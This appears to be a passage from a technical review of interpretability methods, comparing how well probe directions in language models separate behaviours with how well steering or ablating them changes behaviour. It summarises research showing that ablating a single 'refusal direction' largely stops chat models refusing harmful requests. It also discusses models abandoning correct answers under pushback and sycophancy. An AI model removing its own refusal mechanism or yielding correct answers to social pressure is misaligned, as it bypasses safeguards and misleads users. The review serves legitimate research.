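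Checking that the edited hidden state looks normal is not enough to detect wrong-mechanism successes. On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance from normal states detected them with AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46. The wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to normal states than the genuine ones were.

Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They recorded the range of each neuron's activation there in normal runs that gave the same answer, then repeated the intervention with every neuron kept within its range. If much of the preference for the new answer disappears, the intervention relied on abnormal activity. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when just the combination of neurons was abnormal.

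Directions trained to change the output are especially likely to work through hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of their successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when these were visible in individual neurons. A mean difference is less likely to pick out such a pathway, because it is calculated without using the output, but a large enough push along that direction could still activate one.

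The problem may be rare in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, a grammar task where the researchers had kept the trained direction out of the parts of the hidden state most likely to carry the real signal. Both figures could be too low because the test often misses abnormal combinations.

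### Removing the wrong feature

Ablation can produce a false positive by removing a feature that merely correlates with the target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. This happens if the correlated feature widens the gap between the nearest examples of the two classes.

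Suppose a classifier uses only the sign of coordinate m, while coordinate c holds an unrelated concept. In the training data m and c correlate, so a probe for the concept learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). For an example at (m, c) = (1, 2), the probe's score is 2.2, and removing the component along the probe's direction leaves (−0.32, 0.24). This flips the sign of m and so changes the classifier's answer, even though the classifier never used c.

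Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use a given concept. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences and was trained not to use the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing that concept with INLP should not have affected its accuracy. But its accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the data used for removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation words.

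INLP remains popular. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning mean projection or LEACE. But mean projection and LEACE don't solve the problem of correlation either, because they also equalise the class averages of correlated features. If a model is less certain of its answers in the conversations where it gives up, erasing the difference between the classes will also erase some information about certainty. A researcher can check for this by repeating the ablation on conversations matched for certainty, and by testing whether a separate probe can still predict certainty after the ablation.

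Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned this kind of check into two measures. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how well it preserves other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure, defined for probes.) Both are measured with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the properties are independent. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method has to do well on both to be reliable. The table gives results for the grammatical number of the subject in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

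| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Changes the property to its other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the property, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers here, so the large difference between their results comes from removing a value rather than replacing it. Part of that difference may be a measurement problem, because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes were not trained on states like those removal produces. Still, more reliable interventions generally changed BERT's choice of verb more, which suggests that a weak effect from removal can mean that much of the property remains.

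*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reports higher reliability than earlier methods. Their method calculates each push from the model's output, choosing the change that most favours one word over another. A large enough push of this kind is bound to affect the output, so its success doesn't show that the model normally uses the property, though it would make a good positive control.

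### Redundancy and compensation

A model may hold two copies of the same information when either one is enough to produce the reply. Ablating one copy then has no effect, but ablating both changes the reply. A test can also mislead when a behaviour requires two signals together, because inserting only one has no effect. Swapping components in both directions distinguishes these cases. In the table, A and B are both present when the model gives up and both absent when it holds.

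| How the model uses A and B | Insert A where the model holds | Remove A where the model gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | It gives up | It still gives up |
| It needs both | It still holds | It holds |
| It doesn't use A | It still holds | It still gives up |

A study that only ablated A could not distinguish the first row from the third, and one that only inserted A could not distinguish the second from the third. Wu and colleagues found something like the second row in GPT-2's name task. Intervening on a trained direction in the output of one layer's attention component changed the answer as intended about 48% of the time. The figure was 0% for any single attention head and below 20% for the two most important heads together.

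Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, which is called self-repair. In the name task, when researchers ablate the heads that normally copy the name, backup heads become active and the heads that normally work against the correct name do so less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews this and similar findings in other models. Unlike a redundant copy, which exists before the ablation, compensation is a change in the output of later components caused by the ablation. To test for it, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the suspected components at their values from the normal run. If the behaviour now changes, those components were hiding the ablation's effect.

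The backups are harder to find because they may look unimportant until something else is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main set of components first and then measures which of the others have become important. A pushback study can do the same by ablating the direction, looking for components whose ablation now has a larger effect than before, and removing them together with the direction. Removing the same number of unrelated components should serve as a control, since removing enough of any network will change its behaviour.

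Compensation also complicates the comparison with random directions. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that, in a vision model, compensation depends on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the change. A random ablation of the same size may therefore trigger less compensation, which would make the real direction look less important than it is.

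### Nonlinear information

Linear erasure can leave information that later layers still use. Suppose two coordinates are each 1 or −1, and the model gives up when they have the same sign. If all four combinations are equally common, both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing. A linear probe also scores at chance, but a small neural network can predict the behaviour perfectly.

Real hidden states may combine a linear signal with a nonlinear one. If ablation has no effect, the researcher should train a nonlinear probe on the ablated states and test it on new questions. If this probe still predicts the behaviour, the model may be using the information that remains, and the null result applies only to the ablated direction, not to all the information about the decision in the hidden state. This may matter more in some layers than in others. Canby and colleagues found that nonlinear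 interventions were the most reliable in BERT's first nine layers, while a linear intervention was the most reliable in the last three.

### The wrong value, strength or place

Ablation can miss an effect because of the replacement value it uses. In the earlier example, the score was 1 when the model held and 3 when it gave up. Suppose the model gives up whenever the score exceeds 1.5. If ablation replaces 3 with the average, 2, the model still gives up, even though the score fully determines the outcome. Replacing 3 with 1, as an interchange would, makes the model hold. Trying several values between the two class averages would reveal the threshold.

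Steering at a single strength is just as risky. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, covering 150 concepts. Weak steering often left the concept out of the reply, and strong steering often made the reply incoherent. Across all the strengths they tried, only 10.7% to 23.2% of replies were successful, depending on the model and method. For some concepts, steering went from too weak to too strong within a narrow range. In two of the models, directions from linear probes needed a multiplier about 20 times as large as mean differences did. A strength that suits one direction can make another appear to do nothing, so a null result is weak evidence unless each direction was tested over its own range of strengths.

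The test may also intervene at the wrong layer or token. To find the right place, a researcher can copy the whole hidden state between training conversations at each layer and token, then test the direction at the places where copying changes the reply. The right place can be quite specific. In GPT-2's name task, Wu and colleagues' trained direction succeeded about 11% of the time just before layer 8 and 70% just after it, and it almost never succeeded at earlier tokens.

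### Too few conversations

When an intervention test finds no effect, a confidence interval shows how large an effect is still consistent with the data. Suppose ablation changes 8% of replies, half from giving up to holding and half from holding to giving up, so the net effect is zero. The 95% interval runs from roughly −8 to +8 percentage points with 50 independent conversations, and from about −1.8 to +1.8 with 1,000.

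To claim that a direction has no meaningful effect, a researcher should decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points. The claim is justified only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. Even then, the claim covers only the average effect. In this example, the ablation still changed 80 of the 1,000 replies. If ablating random directions changes about as many, the changes are probably noise. If it changes far fewer, the direction may have opposite effects in two groups of conversations, and the researcher should look for what distinguishes them, such as the wording of the objection.

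## What experiments that measured both have found

Few experiments have measured both how well a direction separates two classes and how intervening on that direction changes the model's behaviour. In some, a single direction separates the classes and also changes the behaviour as intended. In others, the direction separates the classes perfectly, but steering the model along it has no effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

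### Directions that both separate and control

Much of the expectation that models use the directions that separate behaviour classes comes from work on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests in each of several chat models. This direction separates the two kinds of request and also controls whether the model refuses. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench dataset, but they largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed the component along the direction at every layer and token. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.

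The labels described the requests, though, not the replies, so the direction may also pick up harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues distinguished from refusal.

Models also have more than one direction that can induce refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that their directions differ. Steering along different directions produced similar refusal rates but different styles of refusal. Ablating one direction built from all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly, so their directions seem to share a large component.

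*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* describes an even clearer case, a direction that stops the small model Gemma 2-2B from wrapping its JSON output in code formatting. The model always adds this formatting unless prompted not to. The direction is the output-weight vector that promotes an opening brace minus the one that promotes the code-formatting marker. It also separates hidden states that lead to output with the formatting from those that lead to output without it.

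This is about the easiest case possible, because the behaviour is a choice between two first tokens and the researchers pushed the last six layers towards one of them. The two classes also differ by an instruction in the prompt, so many directions would separate them. The researchers built one direction from the hidden states of the two classes, and it was almost perpendicular to the direction that worked.

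### The best direction for reading can be a poor one for steering

Sadeghi and Becker compared 14 directions for the same concept in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The directions ranged from a regularised version of the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference. They used 5,882 true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA for truthfulness, and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They measured each direction's AUROC on held-out texts. They then steered with each direction, setting the strengths so that all directions gave the same KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the true answer or positive words.

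The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe moved the answer margin only 21% as much as the mean difference did in LLaMA, 25% as much in Qwen and 64% as much in Gemma.

The angles between the directions explain much of this. Directions at the probe end had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and Sadeghi and Becker could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them as along the mean difference for the same side effect. If only the part of the push along the mean difference affects the answer, the best truthfulness probes should have had 33% to 38% of the mean difference's effect. That prediction is roughly right for LLaMA and Qwen but far too low for Gemma.

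Sentiment initially gave a different result, with the best probes steering about as well as the mean difference and the best intermediate directions steering 27% to 56% better. But the probes were trained on the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24, followed by "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the intermediate directions lost their advantage in LLaMA and Gemma, and in Qwen it shrank from 56% to 31%. A direction at a fixed setting near the probe end had steered 76% to 100% as well as the mean difference, but steered only 22% to 54% as well once the texts matched.

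Matching the texts for truthfulness had the opposite effect in Gemma, where the probe direction at that setting steered 1.30 times as well as the mean difference. This happened because the mean difference's effect on the answer margin fell from 0.56 to 0.19 after the researchers removed an instruction from the steering prompt, while the probe's effect fell only from about 0.36 to 0.25. The size of the gap between a probe and the mean difference therefore depends heavily on the prompts. But in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did.

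The labels in these experiments describe texts, not the model's behaviour. A third concept, "unknown", comes closer to a behaviour class. Sadeghi and Becker labelled 4,000 factual questions by whether any of the model's six answers was correct. The model declined to answer most of the questions it never got right. The probes had AUROCs of 0.915 in LLaMA, 0.945 in Qwen and 0.933 in Gemma. On questions where the model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, steering with the probe raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 32, 28 and 18 percentage points. Steering with the mean difference raised it by 44, 30 and 18 points, so for this concept the best probe steered nearly as well as the mean difference in two of the three models.

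The gap was much wider in the second experiment in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. The researchers asked Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about made-up things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, even on questions it had not been trained on. Yet the model invented an answer to about 70% of the questions about made-up things.

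The researchers wanted the model to refuse more often, but steering along the mean difference made it refuse less often. They then built a second direction from the output weights to promote cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". This direction also separated the groups almost perfectly, and steering along it cut invented answers to about 40% without making the model refuse any real questions. For Norlandia, the model's prediction was to start copying the name, and removing the component along the detection direction barely changed that prediction.

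The researchers then rotated the second direction by 15 degrees towards one that promotes refusal. On 30 harder questions, such as who signed the invented Treaty of Valmora, refusals rose from 13% without steering to 60% with the rotated direction, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. Because the baseline had no steering, this comparison doesn't show what the rotation added. In an earlier trial on 20 easier questions, the model refused 17 with the original direction and 18 with the rotated one.

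### Why the angle between directions doesn't settle the matter

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* warns that the angle between a detector and a known steering direction is a poor guide to whether the detector will steer. JSON formatting is easy to steer, yet the cosine was close to chance when the researchers built the detector from hidden states. A near-right angle therefore may not explain why the mean difference failed to steer for made-up entities, where its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. The two detectors of made-up entities were also nearly perpendicular to each other, with a cosine of 0.11.

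Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map to carry Qwen's mean difference for "unknown" over to Gemma, where it had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own mean difference. Steering Gemma along the mapped direction raised abstention by 7 percentage points on the questions with varying wrong answers, although the negative cosine meant it should have lowered abstention. Gemma's own direction raised it by 18 points and a random direction by 1.

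*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* proposes a different test, checking whether the steering direction also works as a detector. The formatting direction did, with an AUROC close to 1, while the refusal direction separated made-up from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule, and Sadeghi and Becker's results count against one, because some of their mean differences were poor detectors but steered about as well as the best probes, or better.

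### Readable signals that don't move the outcome

A direction can track a feature of the prompt that should affect a decision but doesn't. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested this with a finding from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and less after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts that describe the same outcome as still open or as settled, and computed a mean difference from 756 pairs at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B.

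The settled version scored higher in 91.1% of 756 validation pairs, but in 80.6% of 324 pairs that also asked for a decision (a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5).

Across all the decision prompts, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84 francs larger. This difference fell to 5 francs once Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompt such as its subject and the amount of money involved. They also tested whether pairs with a larger difference in score had a larger difference in decision, and found a correlation of 0.072 for wagers and 0.001 for risk levels. With at most 324 pairs, the 95% interval for the wager correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.18, so a weak relationship is still possible.

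Steering towards "settled" at four strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs. Steering towards "open" should have lowered it but raised it by 12 francs. The median change was zero every time. One would expect this if steering only added noise to the answers, although Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals.

The test in the "open" direction may have been too weak. It used a push of 50, while the two versions of a decision prompt differed in score by 137 on average. If both numbers are on the same scale, the push covered about a third of the average difference. The test towards "settled" was fairer because its largest push was 150.

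The positive control, a task meant to show that steering along the direction works, was also weak. Walsh and Barkett asked the model whether each outcome was settled or only on paper. Steering one way raised the share of "settled" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%, both as expected. But even without steering, the model was right only about 52% of the time, so it could barely do the task.

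In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that would make a model reason better. They trained a transformer with only 3 million parameters on a number puzzle where the player combines up to six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each step and can go back to an earlier one. It solves 71% of puzzles.

Early in the reasoning, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct. Their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end, but this is less impressive because the model had written most of its solution by then.

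Nwadike and colleagues tried steering with 236 settings, varying the layer, token, strength and number of heads, and found no consistent gain. In one set of tests on 256 held-out puzzles, steering with the mean difference corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four correct ones, while a probe direction applied to all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven. The net effect of the mean difference was +0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.9 to +2.7, so a large improvement is unlikely.

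They also trained a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely. In the same tests, it corrected five answers and spoiled three. This vector serves as a positive control, and it failed too. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model doesn't use its own correctness signal or whether no fixed vector can improve results on this task. The second explanation is plausible because each puzzle needs a different next step, which a vector that is the same for every puzzle can't supply. The model might still use the signal to decide when to go back. Steering did change how often it went back, but a proper test would check whether it went back at the right moments.

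A model's decision whether to answer is easier to influence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when four models abstain from answering. A model's confidence predicted abstention in all four, and steering its confidence changed how often it abstained. The researchers attributed 67% of the steering effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

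A measure that detects errors well may not be the best predictor of abstention. Kumaran and colleagues found that the confidence models stated in words distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the calibrated measure did, but still helped predict abstention after they accounted for the calibrated measure.

### When separation predicts steering

The best evidence that separation is informative comes from comparing many behaviours. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, he added to the questions either the answer that matched the behaviour or the one that didn't, recorded the hidden states of Llama 2-7B-Chat at the answer token, and computed the mean difference from 250 pairs. He then used this difference to steer the model on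 500 other questions at seven strengths, and measured how steeply its preference for the matching answer rose with steering strength.

Sets with a higher d-prime along the mean difference were easier to steer, and steering moved fewer of their questions the wrong way. In the six most steerable sets, 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, compared with around half in the six least steerable. An earlier paper from the same project, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), shows the same pattern, with the classes well apart in the nine most steerable sets and overlapping in the nine least steerable.

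Part of the correlation may come from differences in steering strength. Braun steered by adding the mean difference at its full length, which equals the gap between the class averages. A set with a larger gap was therefore steered more strongly and, for a given scatter, also had a higher d-prime. His measurements suggest that the vectors for the most steerable sets were at least about twice as long as those for the least steerable. Stronger steering alone is less likely to explain why fewer questions moved the wrong way, so separation probably does carry some information about steerability. Repeating the comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much.

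The result also applies only to separation along the mean difference. Braun computed d-prime along the Fisher discriminant too, and it didn't correlate significantly with d-prime along the mean difference. Even the least steerable sets separated completely along the Fisher discriminant. This is unsurprising because he measured separation on the 1,000 training examples themselves, far fewer than the model's 4,096 dimensions.

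Braun's findings are compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's. Braun used the same method to find a direction for each behaviour and compared the behaviours, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same behaviour. A low d-prime along the mean difference can indicate that a behaviour will be hard to steer, even though the direction with the highest d-prime is usually not the best one to steer with.

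### Ablating a direction for giving up

Aamir and Bin Adil compared models instead of behaviours. They asked eight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, up to 568 trivia questions. They then objected to each correct answer in four ways: simply doubting it, citing an authority, expressing disappointment or appealing to what other people think. Each kind of objection had five wordings, and they used one wording of each kind for each question.

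To build the direction, they took every question where the model gave up its answer in at least one conversation and kept it in another. For each question, they averaged the hidden states separately for the two groups of conversations and subtracted the "kept" average from the "gave up" average, which cancels out the question's topic and difficulty. They then averaged these differences over all the questions. When testing the direction on a question, they used a version computed from all the others.

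A direction passed the test if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average for labels shuffled within questions. The positive control used the same procedure to distinguish conversations with an objection from those without one, and its AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models. The direction for giving up passed in the three largest models but failed in the five below 7 billion parameters, where its AUROC was between 0.569 and 0.678.

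Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction at every layer in three models and counted how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on held-out questions.

| Model | AUROC | Switches before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fails) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passes) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
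| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passes) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

They conclude that the further a direction clears the 0.70 threshold, the more likely it is to matter causally, but the data provide little support for this. The direction that failed the test had a larger estimated effect than the one that barely passed, so the effects aren't in the same order as the AUROCs. Even if the two orders had matched, with three models that would happen by chance one time in six.

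The intervals also overlap. Judging by the intervals' widths, the difference of 2.7 percentage points between the two Qwen models is only about one standard error. The difference of 6.2 points between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama is about 2.5 standard errors, so those two effects probably differ. But the models also differ in family and training, so AUROC may not be the reason. The AUROCs are uncertain too. Even with 100 independent conversations in each class, an AUROC of 0.71 would have a standard error of nearly 0.04, so 0.710 and 0.778 would be hard to tell apart.

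The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose direction had an AUROC of 0.720, would be a useful test case. Aamir and Bin Adil predict that removing this direction will have no effect, but they postponed the experiment because of its cost.

The effect in Qwen2.5-7B is the study's strongest result, but the control was a failed direction in a different model, so it can't show what removing an arbitrary direction would do in Qwen2.5-7B. The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objection, because each question has only one conversation for each kind of objection. Whenever the model gave up its answer in one conversation and kept it in another, the kind of objection also differed.

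The first layer's attention heads, which have hardly processed the conversation, show signs of this problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57.1% of them separated the classes by more than their individual shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25.0% of those in the middle third of the layers. Aamir and Bin Adil checked by computing a separate direction for each kind of objection. In this model, the four directions had cosines of 0.10 to 0.50 with one another, so they have something in common, but the check no longer controls for the question.

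### Errors as large as the effect

A change of 4.8 percentage points is small compared with several sources of error that Aamir and Bin Adil measured. The first is numerical precision. Researchers often run models with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones to save memory. In a test on one model, this switch changed the label of 11.6% of conversations with one 16-bit format and 10.4% with another. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore ran everything at 32 bits. Any comparison of this kind needs the same precision with and without the intervention.

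Removing a direction required different software from that used for ordinary replies, and with it Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in about 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% normally. The loops were equally common whether or not the direction was removed, so they shouldn't bias the comparison, but the null result still comes from a model that wasn't behaving normally.

Grading adds further noise. Another language model graded the replies, and it agreed with a human, who was one of the authors, on 81.0% of 200 sampled conversations. In 14 of the 200, the grader marked an answer as wrong that the human considered correct. The sample came only from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, so the grader's accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model is unknown. Grading mistakes, if random, would mostly hide a real effect, but they could create a false one if removing the direction changed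 the style of the replies and the grader handled the new style differently.

The definition of giving up can even reverse the direction of a result. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, emotional objections caused fewer switches to a wrong answer than simple doubt did (odds ratio 0.41). When Aamir and Bin Adil also counted replies that committed to no answer, the ratio rose to 1.47, which isn't statistically significant. Depending on the model, 50% to 99% of the apparent withdrawals weren't really withdrawals. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends.

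### The results side by side

| Study and behaviour | Separation | Effect of intervening | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arditi and colleagues: refusal | Mean difference separates harmful from harmless requests | Removing it largely stops refusal, and adding it causes refusal | Labels describe requests, not replies |
| *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*: JSON formatting | One direction separates the two formats | Adding it removes the code formatting every time | The choice comes down to the first token |
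| *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*: made-up entities | AUROC 1.000 | Mean difference reduces refusals; another detector cuts invented answers from about 70% to 40% | Small samples |
| Sadeghi and Becker: truthfulness | Best probes 0.96 to 0.97 | 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect | Gap depends on the prompt |
| Sadeghi and Becker: "unknown" | Probes 0.915 to 0.945 | 73% to 100% of the mean difference's effect | Labels mostly reflect abstention |
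| Walsh and Barkett: risk-taking | 80.6% of decision pairs in the right order | Median change of zero in both directions | Weak positive control |
| Nwadike and colleagues: correct reasoning | AUROC about 0.94 by the end | No consistent gain | Positive control failed |
| Kumaran and colleagues: abstention | Confidence predicts abstention in four models | Steering confidence changes abstention | Steering doesn't test ordinary variation |
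| Braun: 36 behaviours | d-prime varies between behaviours | Higher d-prime goes with stronger steering | Push was larger where the gap was larger |
| Aamir and Bin Adil: giving up an answer | 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778 | −2.1, +1.4 and −4.8 points | Three models, no random directions |

Probes with an AUROC above 0.9 gave directions that ranged from steering nearly as well as the mean difference to steering backwards. Whether steering works may depend more on the type of behaviour. It worked for refusing, abstaining and choosing a format, which are tendencies that adding the same vector can strengthen in every conversation. It failed for solving a puzzle, which requires a different answer each time. This pattern comes from only a handful of studies, and none was designed to test it.

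The interventions in the table all add to a direction or remove it. None is an interchange between ordinary conversations, so even the successful ones don't show how much of the model's normal behaviour the direction explains. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used an interchange to estimate that share for sycophancy on instruction, and found it was about 30%.
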